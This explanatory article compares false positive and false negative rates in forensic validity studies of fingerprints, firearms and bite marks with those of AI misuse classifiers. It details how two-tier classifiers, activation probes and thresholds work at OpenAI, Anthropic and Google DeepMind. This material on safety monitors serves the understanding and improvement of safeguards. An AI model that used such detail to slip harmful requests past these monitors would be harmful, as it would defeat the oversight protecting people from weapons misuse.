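# False Positive and False Negative Rates in Forensic Validity Studies and AI Misuse Classifiers

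## The two kinds of error and how they are measured

A misuse classifier is an automated system that flags or blocks requests to an AI model, or the model's answers, when they look harmful. Companies that run large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, use these classifiers because training a model to refuse dangerous requests is not reliable enough by itself. The companies worry most about requests involving cyberattacks and biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. A classifier produces a false positive, or false alarm, when it flags a harmless request, and a false negative, or miss, when it lets a harmful one through.

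Forensic science has the same pair of errors. A firearms examiner compares two fired bullets or cartridge cases and judges whether they came from the same gun. The examiner may declare a match between items from different guns (a false positive) or rule out a match between items from the same gun (a false negative). Reformers have worked mostly on false positives, and *The Neglected Error* (Cuellar, 2025) argues that false negatives have gone largely unmeasured. AI developers often publish one error rate without the other, so the forensic dispute may offer them guidance. How far that guidance applies to AI classifiers depends on exactly what each rate measures.

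### A filter in two tiers

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September 2026, describes a working two-tier system for detecting misuse. Every conversation first passes through a fast classifier that picks out those about biology and chemistry or about cybersecurity, the areas in which OpenAI fears severe misuse. This classifier sorts only by topic and does not assess harm. The, selected conversations then go to a slower language model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoner. It classifies each answer using a taxonomy of threats and blocks those that the taxonomy ranks as high-risk.

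A pupil who asks how a flu virus enters a cell would probably trigger the first tier and still get an answer. Someone who asks for help troubleshooting a respiratory virus experiment probably would not get an answer, unless they belong to OpenAI's access programme for vetted biologists. OpenAI lists that kind of help as restricted because it is dual-use, meaning it could serve legitimate work or harm. For higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds classifiers that analyse the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes to produce each word. When the pattern suggests that harmful text is coming, the system holds back the answer until a separate check clears or blocks it.

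The arrangement saves money and changes the consequence of a false alarm. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar cascade at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. A flag from the first stage leads to a second check instead of a refusal, so the first stage can have a higher false positive rate, and a small, cheap model is good enough. In one version, about 10% of traffic went on to the second stage. The first-stage model cost about a third as much to run as the second-stage model, but it accounted for 77% of the total cost because it had to read everything. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a variant built at Google DeepMind with two cut-off scores. The cheap classifier allows anything that scores below the lower cut-off, blocks anything above the upper one, and sends the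 rest to a language model.

A request may still get an answer after a final flag. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), a flagged biology request to the company's Claude Fable 5 model goes to a less capable model, which answers instead. Anthropic calls this a fallback.

### Four outcomes and five rates

Set the truth about each request against the classifier's verdict and there are four possible outcomes.

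| | The request is harmful | The request is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier flags it | True positive (a catch) | False positive (a false alarm) |
| The classifier lets it through | False negative (a miss) | True negative |

With TP, FP, FN and TN standing for the number of requests in each cell, the standard measures are these:

- False positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of harmless requests that the classifier flags.
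- Specificity = TN / (TN + FP), the share of harmless requests that it lets through. It equals 1 − false positive rate.
- False negative rate, or miss rate = FN / (FN + TP), the share of harmful requests that it lets through.
- Recall, which forensic scientists and doctors call sensitivity = TP / (TP + FN), the share of harmful requests that it catches. It equals 1 − false negative rate.
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flags that are right.

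Each of the first four measures uses only one column of the table. Precision uses the top row, which spans both columns, so it depends on the base rate, the share of requests that are harmful. A 1% false positive rate means that the classifier flags 1% of harmless requests, but people often misread it as meaning that 1% of flags are wrong. When harmful requests are rare, nearly all flags can be wrong.

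Cuellar gives the same formulas for firearms, with a same-source pair in place of a harmful request. But besides identification (same source) and elimination (different source), an examiner can answer "inconclusive", and the table has no cell for that. How researchers count inconclusives can change an error rate a good deal. Cuellar reproduces figures for a study by the Ames Laboratory, taken from a 2016 report by the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Examiners in that study judged 2,178 pairs from different guns and gave 1,421 eliminations, 735 inconclusives and 22 false identifications. The council left out the inconclusives and got a false positive rate of 1.5% (22 of 1,443). Including them in the denominator lowers the rate to 1.0%.

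### Moving the threshold

Most classifiers produce a score, commonly between 0 and 1, and the developer picks a threshold above which the safeguard activates. Lowering the threshold makes the classifier miss fewer harmful requests but raise more false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. The trade-off exists because some harmless requests score higher than some harmful ones. For example, a company testing its own network and a criminal probing someone else's may type nearly the same thing.

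*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) reports error rates for a classifier built at the company Reflection AI. The test set held 1,000 harmful requests about attack techniques and 750 harmless requests about cybersecurity. At a high threshold, the classifier caught 67.6% of the harmful requests and flagged 2.0% of the harmless ones. At a lower threshold, it caught 78.7% and flagged 5.73%. Lowering the threshold therefore caught 111 more harmful requests and produced 28 more false alarms. This ratio looks favorable only because the test set held more harmful requests than harmless ones, unlike the traffic of a real service.

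Neither error rate means much alone, as the extreme cases show. A filter that blocks every request has a recall of 100%, but its false positive rate is also 100% and nobody can use the model. A filter that blocks nothing has a false positive rate of zero and a miss rate of 100%. Cuellar notes that an examiner who called every pair of bullets an elimination would also have a false positive rate of zero, but the method would be useless. Cuellar compares the two errors to those of a car alarm. If it goes off whenever a bird lands on the roof, the owner stops trusting it, and if its settings are too narrow, it stays silent during a break-in. Rates between the extremes also have to be read together. A filter that flags 30% of requests at random has a recall of 30% and a false positive rate of 30%, so a recall of 30% doesn't by itself show whether a filter does better than chance.

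Researchers often plot recall against the false positive rate for every possible threshold, which gives the ROC curve, and then summarize the curve by the area under it, which is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0.5 for random guessing. This area can hide how well a classifier performs at the thresholds a service would actually use. In the test just described, the classifier that Alfano and colleagues built had the largest area under the full curve (0.962), but all three general-purpose language models they compared it with did better at false positive rates below 10%, where a commercial service would have to operate.

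Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", which means deliberately setting its cybersecurity classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. Two months later it went the other way in biology, cutting fallbacks there by about 85% by its own count. A developer can achieve a drop like that by raising the threshold, which increases misses, or by building a classifier that better separates harmful requests from harmless ones, which need not increase them. Anthropic rewrote the rules behind the classifier and retrained it, so better discrimination presumably explains at least part of the drop, but the 85% figure doesn't show how much.

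### Why most flags are wrong when harm is rare

In a hypothetical example, a model receives 100 million requests, of which 100 are harmful, and its classifier has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%. The classifier catches 95 of the harmful requests and misses 5. It also flags 1% of the 99,999,900 harmless requests, which makes 999,999 false alarms. Only 95 of the just over one million flags are correct, so precision is about 0.0095%, or one correct flag in roughly 10,500.

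Nothing is wrong with either error rate. The trouble is that the 1% applies to a pool a million times larger than the pool to which the 95% applies. Writing b for the base rate, the general formula is:

precision = (recall × b) / (recall × b + false positive rate × (1 − b))

When b is tiny, this is very close to b × recall / false positive rate. Here recall / false positive rate is 95, so a flagged request is about 95 times as likely to be harmful as a request picked at random. That is strong evidence by most standards, but 95 times one in a million is still only about one in 10,500. Better recall would hardly help. If the classifier caught all 100 harmful requests, about one flag in 10,000 would be correct. For half of the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to just under one in a million.

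By the same arithmetic, precision on a test set poorly predicts precision in use. At the higher threshold, 676 of the 691 flags (98%) in the Reflection AI test were correct. If recall and the false positive rate stayed the same in traffic where one request in a million is harmful, only about one flag in 30,000 would be correct.

The false positive rate would be lower on real traffic, because most of it has nothing to do with hacking. At the same setting, Alfano and colleagues' classifier flagged only 0.09% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions. A false positive rate therefore depends on which harmless requests were tested, and a reader needs to know what they were. It also depends on the unit of counting, because a classifier has more chances to err in a long session. If each of 200 steps had an independent 0.1% chance of a false flag, about 18% of sessions would have at least one. Because one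 false flag can interrupt a harmless session, Alfano and colleagues set their thresholds by the share of whole sessions flagged.

A second tier reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose the first tier passes on 98% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones, and the second blocks 97% of the harmful requests it receives and 10% of the harmless ones. Together they have a recall of about 95% and a false positive rate of 1%, the same as the classifier in the example. The slow model now has to read about 10 million requests instead of 100 million. Only about one in 100,000 of these is harmful, though that is ten times the share in the full traffic. No second tier can raise recall above 98%, because it never receives the other 2% of harmful requests. A recall figure should therefore cover both tiers, as the one in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) does for an earlier set of models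 with the same two-tier design.

The rarity of attacks also explains why Kramár and colleagues, when picking a threshold, gave the false positive rate on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of a false negative rate. In the invented example, one percentage point of false alarms is a million requests, while one percentage point of misses is a single request. A ten-to-one weighting of the rates therefore still treats one miss as far more serious than one false alarm.

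### How the two fields line up

In both fields, "positive" is a neutral term meaning that the test has found what it is designed to detect, though that target differs between the fields.

| | Firearms comparison | Misuse classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | A match | A harmful request |
| False positive | Items from different guns declared a match | A harmless request flagged |
| False negative | Items from the same gun declared not to match | A harmful request let through |
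| Error usually thought worse | False positive | False negative |

In a criminal case, a false identification can help convict an innocent person, while a false elimination may let a guilty one go, and most lawyers think the first outcome is worse. With an AI misuse classifier, the false negative is worse because it could help someone build a weapon, whereas a false positive leaves a user with no answer or one from a weaker model. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, and said it expected many false positives and accepted them because misuse in biology could be catastrophic.

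When in doubt, a cautious forensic examiner withholds a positive verdict, whereas a cautious developer sets a misuse classifier to give one. Reporting only the false positive rate leaves out false negatives in both fields. In a study of firearms examiners, those are the errors that courts fear less, but for a misuse classifier, they are the errors it exists to prevent.

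## Why forensic science put false identifications first

Forensic scientists generally regard false identifications as far more serious than false eliminations. Monson, Smith and Bajic (2022), researchers at the FBI and Ames laboratories in the US, explain this in *Planning, design and logistics of a decision analysis study* by citing a principle that they trace back to Roman times. The eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone expressed it as "better that ten guilty persons escape than that one innocent suffer", and the US Supreme Court endorsed the same idea in 1895.

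Blackstone's ratio implies a threshold for conviction. Suppose convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, and correct verdicts do no harm. If p is the probability that the defendant is guilty, the expected harm is 10 × (1 − p) from convicting and p from acquitting. Convicting is less harmful only when p is above 10/11, or about 91%. Jurors who followed this rule would acquit a defendant they thought 85% likely to be guilty, and over many trials they would knowingly release a lot of guilty people. As Cuellar notes, people have argued for more than two centuries about whether ten is the right number. At five to one, the threshold would fall only to 83%.

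The ratio concerns verdicts, though, and forensic examiners don't deliver verdicts. It applies to examiners' errors only if false identifications make juries more likely to convict innocent people and false eliminations make them more likely to acquit guilty ones. The errors usually have these effects, and most of the argument for putting false identifications first depends on that.

### The argument in the Mitchell case

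The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, gave the argument its best-known form in *United States of America v. Byron Mitchell* (2004). Prosecutors had tied Mitchell to a robbery partly through two latent prints (marks that fingers leave unintentionally on objects), one on a car's gearshift knob and the other on a door handle. Under *Daubert*, a 1993 Supreme Court decision, federal judges must check that expert evidence is reliable before a jury hears it, and the method's error rate is one factor they can consider. The FBI had sent the prints to state agencies around the country. Many matched them to Mitchell but some failed to, and Mitchell cited the failures as evidence that the method was unreliable.

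The judges replied that Mitchell was counting the wrong errors. Prosecutors were offering a match as evidence, so the court needed to know how often examiners declare a false match. The judges accepted that a method that often missed real matches might be a poor tool for the police, but they called the false negative rate "immaterial" to whether a jury should hear about a positive identification.

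"Immaterial" is slightly too strong, because the weight of a declared match, like that of a classifier's flag, depends on sensitivity divided by the false positive rate. With a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, the ratio is 90. Halving the sensitivity or doubling the false positive rate cuts it to 45. In practice, however, the false positive rate can vary much more. Estimates of it from the two main fingerprint studies differ by a factor of about 25, and sensitivity would have to fall from 100% to 4% to change the ratio as much. The false positive rate, which the court focused on, is therefore the more important number for a jury weighing a match.

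The court also limited its claim to testimony that identifies someone, but its reasoning supports the more general rule that the relevant error rate is the one for the verdict people are relying on. If an examiner testifies that a suspect's gun did not fire a bullet, the relevant rate is the rate of false eliminations. The developer of a misuse classifier relies on the requests it passes being harmless, so the relevant rate is the miss rate.

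In a footnote, the judges added a second argument, that evidence about false negatives is "often equivocal". A high false negative rate could mean that a method is prone to both kinds of error, or that it is very conservative, allowing many misses to avoid false identifications. The judges compared this conservative approach to a criminal jury's, quoted Blackstone, and suggested that the state examiners who couldn't match Mitchell's prints may simply have been careful. Monson and colleagues quote this passage with approval in explaining their own study of firearms examiners.

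The court had weaker evidence for its conclusion that false identifications were very rare. Its best evidence was that state agencies had searched nearly 70 million records without matching the prints to anyone except Mitchell. Each record covered ten fingers and there were two prints to compare, which made about 1.4 billion comparisons. But in such a search a computer discards nearly all the records, and a human examiner sees only the closest candidates. The search is therefore little evidence of how often examiners mistake a close look-alike for a match.

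The judges also relied on how few false identifications had come to light in practice. *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), a report by the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), rebuts this kind of reasoning. A former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit had testified that the error rate was one in 11 million, because the FBI knew of one mistake among 11 million identifications. PCAST pointed out that this assumes someone discovered every mistake.

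### The errors that drove reform

Another mistake came to light in 2004, the year of the *Mitchell* decision. That March, terrorists bombed commuter trains in Madrid and killed 191 people. An FBI examiner matched a latent print from the case to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, and claimed "100 percent certainty", although the Spanish authorities couldn't confirm the match. Mayfield had no passport and said he hadn't left the United States in ten years. According to Cole's *More Than Zero* (2005), US authorities still held him for two weeks as a material witness, almost solely because of the print.

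According to PCAST's account of the mistaken match, the first examiner marked seven features in the latent print and later reinterpreted five of them to fit Mayfield's print better. FBI examiners then began to find more features that weren't there. Reviewers blamed this partly on confirmation bias, the tendency to see what one already expects.

A jury convicted Stephan Cowans of shooting a police officer in Boston after two experts matched the shooter's thumbprint to him, calling it "unique and identical". He spent more than five years in prison before DNA tests ruled him out. By 2016, DNA tests had cleared 342 people convicted in the United States, including 20 who had received death sentences. In roughly half of these cases, prosecutors had relied partly on experts whose methods nobody had properly tested or who made invalid claims of accuracy.

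The same DNA work identified 147 of the real perpetrators. Convicting the wrong person usually leaves the real perpetrator free, so a false identification can cause both harms, while a false elimination ordinarily causes only the second. This strengthens the case for worrying about false identifications.

Reformers noticed false identifications partly because those errors are more likely to be discovered. A wrongly convicted prisoner has a strong reason to get the evidence examined again. When an examiner wrongly rules out a guilty person's gun or fingerprints, nobody has a comparable reason to reopen the case. Known mistakes would therefore include more false identifications even if both errors were equally common.

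### The first error rates

Fingerprint experts had long claimed that there was nothing to measure. A 1984 Justice Department publication called the method "infallible". In 2002, a federal judge, Louis Pollak, ruled that nobody had tested it scientifically, but he soon reversed himself. Issues in Science and Technology's *Fingerprints* reports that every judge who took up the question afterwards admitted the evidence. New Jersey's Supreme Court has since ordered a hearing on the reliability of fingerprint evidence, according to a notice published with Criminal Legal News' *Beyond Reasonable Doubt*.

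The main push for testing came from *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States*, a 2009 report that Congress had ordered from the National Research Council, the research arm of the US National Academies. The report broadly criticized the scientific basis of several forensic methods. Its committee concluded that researchers hadn't done enough studies to establish how reliable firearms comparisons were.

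The usual remedy is a black-box study. Researchers give examiners samples whose true source only the researchers know, then count the mistakes. It is called black-box because the researchers don't try to find out how the examiners reached their conclusions.

*Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2011) reported the first large study of this kind for fingerprints. An FBI committee had recommended such research after the Mayfield affair. The researchers recruited 169 examiners with a median of ten years' experience and gave each about 100 pairs of prints from a pool of 744. Of these pairs, 520 came from the same finger and 224 from different fingers. The researchers made the different-finger pairs hard by searching a database covering 58 million people for prints that closely resembled the latent ones.

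The examiners made six false identifications in 4,083 comparisons of prints from different fingers, a false positive rate of 0.1%. They wrongly excluded 7.5% of the pairs from the same finger, so the false negative rate was about 50 times higher. Only five examiners made a false identification, but 85% made at least one false exclusion. Yet 65% of the participants had said they weren't aware of having made a false exclusion since their training. Overall, 99.8% of identifications were correct, compared with 88.9% of exclusions. These two percentages depend on the proportion of pairs that came from the same finger, just as a classifier's precision depends on the base rate.

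Three years later, the Miami-Dade police published a second fingerprint study, *Reliability of the ACE-V Process* (Pacheco, Cerchiai and Stoiloff, 2014). It tested 109 examiners and found the same false negative rate, 7.5%, but a false positive rate of 3.0%. When a second examiner verified the conclusions, the false negative rate fell to 2.9% and the false positive rate to 0.0%. However, second examiners checked only 15 of the 42 false identifications, so the 0.0% is less impressive than it looks. The researchers also suspected that 35 of the 42 were clerical slips. PCAST still counted them, arguing that researchers shouldn't discard errors after seeing the results.

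Baldwin, Bajic and colleagues (2014) carried out the first firearms study that PCAST considered properly designed, *A Study of False-Positive and False-Negative Error Rates in Cartridge Case Comparisons*. The Ames Laboratory team had collaborators fire 800 cartridges from each of 25 new Ruger pistols, then sent 15 sets of cartridge cases to each of 218 examiners. Each set held three cases from one gun and a fourth from either the same gun or a different one. The fourth case came from the same gun in five of the 15 sets, but the examiners didn't know the proportion.

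Unlike in the fingerprint results, false identifications were more common than false eliminations. Examiners made the 22 false identifications already mentioned, a rate of 1.01%, but only four false eliminations in 1,090 same-source comparisons (0.367%). Five examiners made 20 of the 22 false identifications and most made none, so the average rate describes few individual examiners.

Baldwin and colleagues doubted their own false negative rate of 0.367%. Examiners judged a larger share of the known cartridge cases, 2.3%, too poorly marked to use. Some false eliminations may therefore have come from a gun that left bad marks, in which case the rate overstates the examiners' own mistakes. Some participants also said that they couldn't eliminate any pair in this test because all the guns were the same model, so they could not have made a false elimination.

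### What PCAST required and what it reported

PCAST treated the two errors alike in its formal criteria for the scientific validity of a forensic method. It required several independent studies that measure both a method's false positive rate and its sensitivity, and it said that nobody can judge the weight of a match without both. But it called the false positive rate "especially important" because false positives can lead directly to wrongful convictions. It acknowledged in a footnote that false negatives can also contribute to them.

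PCAST's instructions for presenting error rates in court, however, concern the false positive rate. PCAST wanted jurors to hear the upper end of the plausible range as well as the best estimate. If examiners make no errors in 100 independent tests, the true rate could still be 3%, because a method with that error rate would get through 100 tests without a mistake about 5% of the time (0.97^100 ≈ 0.048). PCAST estimated the false positive rate in the Ames study at 1.5%, with an upper end of 2.2%, or 1 in 46.

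PCAST's table of firearms studies lists eliminations, inconclusive answers and false identifications, but only for comparisons of items from different guns. It therefore omits the four false eliminations in the Ames study, although Baldwin and colleagues had included the false negative rate in their title. In its formal finding on firearms, PCAST asks experts to report "the error rates" from black-box studies, but then gives only the false positive rate.

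For this study, the omission would hardly have misled a jury, because examiners correctly identified 1,075 of the 1,090 same-source sets, a sensitivity of 98.6%. When sensitivity is that close to 100%, the weight of a match depends almost entirely on the false positive rate. But a reader can learn this only from the original study, and a different method might have had a sensitivity of 50%.

The fingerprint chapter has a similar table, with false positives only. In a footnote, PCAST gives a sensitivity of 92.5% for the FBI study, which appears to be wrong. That figure is 100% minus the 7.5% false negative rate, a subtraction that works only if examiners reach a firm conclusion on every pair, and in this study they often didn't. According to Ulery and colleagues, of the comparisons that examiners made with usable prints, 59% involved the same finger and 36.5% ended in an identification, almost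 always a correct one. Examiners therefore identified about 62% of the same-finger pairs (36.5 divided by 59). They wrongly excluded 7.5% and left roughly 30% undecided.

The footnote gives a sensitivity of 92.5%, but under PCAST's own definition it should be about 62%, or about 89% if undecided answers are excluded. Correcting the figure would lower the weight of a fingerprint match by no more than a third, which is small compared with the difference between the two studies' false positive rates. But the error is large for a police force that wants to know how many real matches its examiners find. PCAST was writing mainly for courts, and it seems to have been more careful in checking the numbers that courts would use.

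### The later FBI and Ames study

PCAST concluded that firearms comparison fell short of scientific validity because only one properly designed study existed. Another, which FBI researchers had begun planning in 2012, was already under way. Monson and colleagues describe it as a deliberately difficult test. The researchers chose guns and ammunition that tend to leave few useful marks, and included barrels and slides made one after another with the same tool, which makes their marks hard to tell apart. Examiners compared one questioned item with two from a known gun. About a third of the sets were true matches, but the share varied between packets so that examiners couldn't use it to guess the answers.

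In the round that measured accuracy, 173 examiners made 8,640 comparisons. Their results stand below beside those of the earlier studies.

| Study | Items compared | Examiners | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ulery and colleagues | Fingerprints | 169 | 0.1% | 7.5% |
| Pacheco and colleagues | Fingerprints | 109 | 3.0% | 7.5% |
| Baldwin and colleagues | Cartridge cases | 218 | 1.01% | 0.367% |
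| FBI and Ames study (Monson and colleagues) | Bullets | 173 | 0.656% | 2.87% |
| FBI and Ames study (Monson and colleagues) | Cartridge cases | 173 | 0.933% | 1.87% |

All of these studies measured both errors, so missing data alone can't explain why false identifications took priority. Monson and colleagues list 18 firearms studies, including their own, and give both error rates for 13, but Cuellar reviewed 28 studies and found that fewer than half reported both. Eight of Monson's 13 had no errors of either kind, probably more because the tests were easy than because the examiners were skilled.

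For cartridge cases, the two Ames studies found nearly the same false positive rate, but the false negative rate was about five times as high in the second. Perhaps examiners working with poor-quality marks stayed careful to avoid false identifications and accepted more false eliminations. But the guns and ammunition also differed, so the comparison can't show whether this explanation is right.

### Caution or error

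That possibility fits the *Mitchell* footnote, in which a high false negative rate may only result from caution. Ulery and colleagues offer some support, noting that fingerprint examiners work in a culture that treats false positives as more serious. They give this as one reason why examiners did better on different-finger pairs than on same-finger ones. Their other reasons are that an exclusion usually takes less information than an identification and that the same-finger pairs included more poor-quality prints, neither of which has to do with caution.

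But the argument works only when the false negative rate is read without the false positive rate. Suppose two laboratories each miss 10% of true matches, but one makes false identifications in 0.1% of different-source comparisons and the other in 5%. The first may well be cautious, while the second is plainly error-prone. The false positive rate is just as ambiguous on its own, since a very low rate can come from skill or from rarely declaring a match. The footnote is therefore a good reason to read the two rates together, but not to ignore the false negative rate.

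The court's argument also changes meaning when it is used in research. The state examiners in *Mitchell* had said that they *could not* match the prints. In the studies, a false negative is an examiner's wrong conclusion that two items came from different sources, which is a stronger claim. An examiner who isn't sure can answer "inconclusive", so it is hard to attribute wrongly eliminating the true source to caution.

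The fingerprint data support the same conclusion. Examiners who correctly excluded more of the different-finger pairs also tended to make more false exclusions, as one would expect if some examiners exclude more readily than others. Examiners with high false negative rates also tended to find fewer of the true matches. These errors don't imply carelessness, because examiners rated only 13 of 450 false exclusions as very easy or obvious and so recognized most of the comparisons as at least somewhat demanding.

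Laboratories could catch many false exclusions by having a second examiner check exclusions. Professional guidelines at the time required this check for every identification but made it optional for exclusions. Ulery and colleagues estimated that one examiner would wrongly exclude 5.3% of all same-finger pairs, a total that includes prints too poor to compare, and that two examiners working independently would both wrongly exclude only 0.85%. Ordinary casework produces so many exclusions that checking them all would be expensive, and many laboratories spend their checking time on identifications instead.

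## The case for measuring wrongful exclusions too

A laboratory that checks every identification but few of its exclusions assumes that a wrongful exclusion does little harm. Maria Cuellar, a statistician and criminologist at the University of Pennsylvania, argues in *The Neglected Error* that it can do serious harm, sometimes to innocent people. She accepts that convicting an innocent person may be worse than freeing a guilty one, and that courts therefore have reason to weigh the two errors differently, but she thinks both should still be measured.

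### How a rule can produce a perfect rate

The opposite of Cuellar's examiner, who calls every pair an elimination, is one who calls every pair a match and so never makes a false elimination. Nobody works like that, but some laboratories come closer to calling every pair a match than one might expect.

Firearms examiners distinguish two sorts of marks. Class characteristics, such as caliber or the number of grooves in the barrel, are common to all guns of a model. Individual characteristics are the fine scratches that examiners believe differ from one gun to the next. *The Overlooked Risks of Non-Validated Exclusions* (2024), the first version of Cuellar's paper, cites a comment from the Association of Firearm and Tool Mark Examiners that many laboratories don't allow an elimination based on individual characteristics. Under such a rule, an examiner who compares bullets from two guns of the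 same model can answer only "identification" or "inconclusive". The false elimination rate for those comparisons is then zero, even if the examiners are no better than anyone else at telling guns apart.

This part of the argument is arithmetic and hard to dispute, but it doesn't show that the missing rate is large. False elimination rates in the main fingerprint and firearms studies ranged from about 0.4% to 7.5%, so a reader who sees only a false positive rate could be missing a trivial problem or a substantial one.

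### Exclusions by common sense

Many people think, with some reason, that ruling out a source is easier than matching one. Any number of similarities could be a coincidence, but one real difference is enough to exclude a source. For example, a .45 caliber bullet can't have come from a .22 caliber barrel.

Cuellar objects that the difference has to be real, and examiners often judge that by intuition. For example, an examiner might rely on common sense to exclude a suspect with several missing teeth when a bite mark seems to show a full set. That exclusion could be wrong, because the suspect may have worn a dental prosthesis or the skin may have distorted the mark. Hair comparison has a similar problem, because hairs from one head can be quite different and there is no large database showing how much they vary. In one hair study that Cuellar cites, examiners often classified the same hairs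 differently on different days.

Even the reformers were more lenient about exclusions than about identifications. The National Research Council's 2009 report called bite-mark comparison inherently weak, yet its committee thought it reasonable to assume that the method could sometimes reliably exclude suspects. The 2018 guidelines of the American Board of Forensic Odontology, which represents forensic dentists, let examiners report a person as "excluded" or "not excluded" but not as identified. Cuellar points to research in which examiners couldn't reliably agree on whether a mark was a bite mark. If they can't agree on that, they have no better basis for excluding someone than for identifying him.

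She concedes that some exclusions are safe, since almost anyone with a little training can tell a loop from a whorl in a fingerprint, or one shoe-sole pattern from another. She still wants researchers to measure the error rate for these, which seems a poor use of money while harder exclusions go untested. Her stronger point is that nobody has defined an "easy" case, so examiners can gradually start treating harder ones as easy. She also notes that a study of comparisons using all the marks doesn't give an error rate for exclusions based on class characteristics alone, because the two may be different methods.

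The first tier of a two-tier misuse classifier rules out most requests by topic alone, as an examiner rules out a gun by its caliber.

### Three guns and one bullet

Cuellar argues that eliminations can lead to an identification in a closed pool, where investigators assume that the true source is one of a fixed set of suspects or weapons. If an examiner eliminates every gun in the pool but one, investigators may treat the last gun as identified, even though nobody has found a match.

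Suppose someone fires a shot at a party, and the police collect three pistols of the same model from Alan, Beth and Carl. The bullet is too damaged for a positive match, so the examiner can only eliminate a gun or answer "inconclusive". The examiner wrongly eliminates Alan's gun, which fired the bullet, correctly eliminates Beth's, and answers "inconclusive" for Carl's. If the police are certain that one of the three guns fired the bullet, they will conclude that it was Carl's. An examiner with a false positive rate of zero could make this mistake, because it doesn't involve declaring a match.

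How often this happens depends on the false elimination rate. Suppose that the examiner wrongly eliminates the true gun 3% of the time, about the rate for bullets in the later FBI and Ames study, and correctly eliminates a wrong gun 60% of the time. Suppose also that the three guns are equally likely at the start and that the examiner judges each one independently. The chance of seeing Alan's and Beth's guns eliminated and Carl's left over is:

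- 0.60 × 0.60 × 0.97 ≈ 0.349 if Carl's gun fired the bullet
- 0.03 × 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.0072 if Alan's gun did
- 0.60 × 0.03 × 0.40 = 0.0072 if Beth's gun did

The probability that it was Carl's gun is therefore 0.349 / (0.349 + 0.0072 + 0.0072), or about 96%. The police would be wrong in about one in 25 such cases. If the false elimination rate were 20% instead of 3%, they would be wrong in one in four. Because the prosecution relies on eliminations here, a jury weighing this evidence against Carl needs the false elimination rate, which fits the reasoning in *Mitchell*.

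Now suppose the true gun may not be among the three. If someone took it home before the police arrived, there is still a 0.60 × 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.144 probability that the examiner would eliminate Alan's and Beth's guns but not Carl's. The table shows how this possibility affects the case against Carl.

| Initial chance that the true gun is outside the pool | Carl's gun fired the bullet | Alan's or Beth's did | A gun outside the pool did |
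|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96% | 4% | 0% |
| 10% | 85% | 3% | 12% |
| 20% | 74% | 3% | 23% |
| 50% | 44% | 2% | 54% |

The growing risk in the last column comes from the chance that the true gun is outside the pool, not from false eliminations. When it is outside, the examiner is right to eliminate Alan's and Beth's. With a false elimination rate of zero and only a 10% chance of an outside gun, the police would still wrongly settle on Carl's about 12% of the time. So measuring the false negative rate better would fix only part of the problem, often the smaller part. The rest depends on how the detectives chose the pool, which an examiner usually can't judge.

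In the 2024 version, Cuellar devises two scenarios loosely based on real cases. In one, the police have two brothers as suspects and a hair without its root. A laboratory can get only mitochondrial DNA from such a hair, and brothers share it, so the police turn to a hair microscopist. The microscopist excludes one brother and says only that the other is a possible source. The prosecutor then tells the court that all the evidence points to the second brother.

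In the other scenario, the police suspect two Asian men and a Black man, and a microscopist says that the hair did not come from an Asian person. Cuellar supposes that the hair evidence by itself is 100 times more probable if the Black man is the source than if he isn't, which gives him a likelihood ratio of 100. She represents the police's certainty about the suspect pool as one million and says that the three men's likelihood ratios must add up to that number. The two Asian men's ratios are zero, so the Black man's rises from 100 to one million.

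The sum is invalid because the likelihood ratios of different suspects don't have to add up to a fixed total. But a correct calculation supports her conclusion even more strongly. If one of three men must be the source and the examiner rules out two with certainty, the probability that the third is the source is 100%, however weak the hair evidence against him. That certainty comes entirely from the two exclusions and the closed pool, and in her scenario nobody has measured the reliability of either.

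Knowing about the pool can also distort an examiner's judgment. According to Scientific American, examiners who have reason to suspect a particular weapon may unconsciously focus on similarities and ignore conflicting evidence. In the invented case, an examiner who knows that two of the three guns have been excluded may start to see Carl's as a match.

The closed-pool argument doesn't apply to misuse classifiers, because letting a harmful request through doesn't cast suspicion on another user.

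### Do studies really leave out false negatives?

Cuellar states in the abstract of *The Neglected Error* that many validity studies report only false positive rates, but her own count of 28 firearms studies includes no such group. She reports that 45% give both rates, 20% don't separate the two errors, and 35% report no errors or had none. The May 2025 version still contains both the statement and the 45% figure.

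The 28 studies come from an earlier review, *Methodological Problems in Every Black-Box Study of Forensic Firearm Comparisons* (Cuellar, Vanderplas and colleagues, 2024). The percentages also don't give whole numbers of studies out of 28, since 45% is 12.6 studies, 20% is 5.6 and 35% is 9.8. They fit a total of 20 studies exactly (nine, four and seven). They could also fit 28 if Cuellar rounded to the nearest 5%, with 12, six and ten studies for example. The 45% figure is therefore best treated as approximate.

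The three groups also give mixed evidence of neglect. The 20% that merge the errors are a real problem. If a study has 900 pairs from the same gun and 100 from different guns, and examiners make no false eliminations and five false identifications, the combined error rate is 0.5% but the false positive rate is 5%. In the 35% group, a study whose examiners made no errors has in effect reported both rates as zero, provided it tested both kinds of pair, so some of that group belongs with the 45%. This may partly explain why the FBI researchers' list, mentioned earlier, looks better, since it counts error-free studies as giving both rates.

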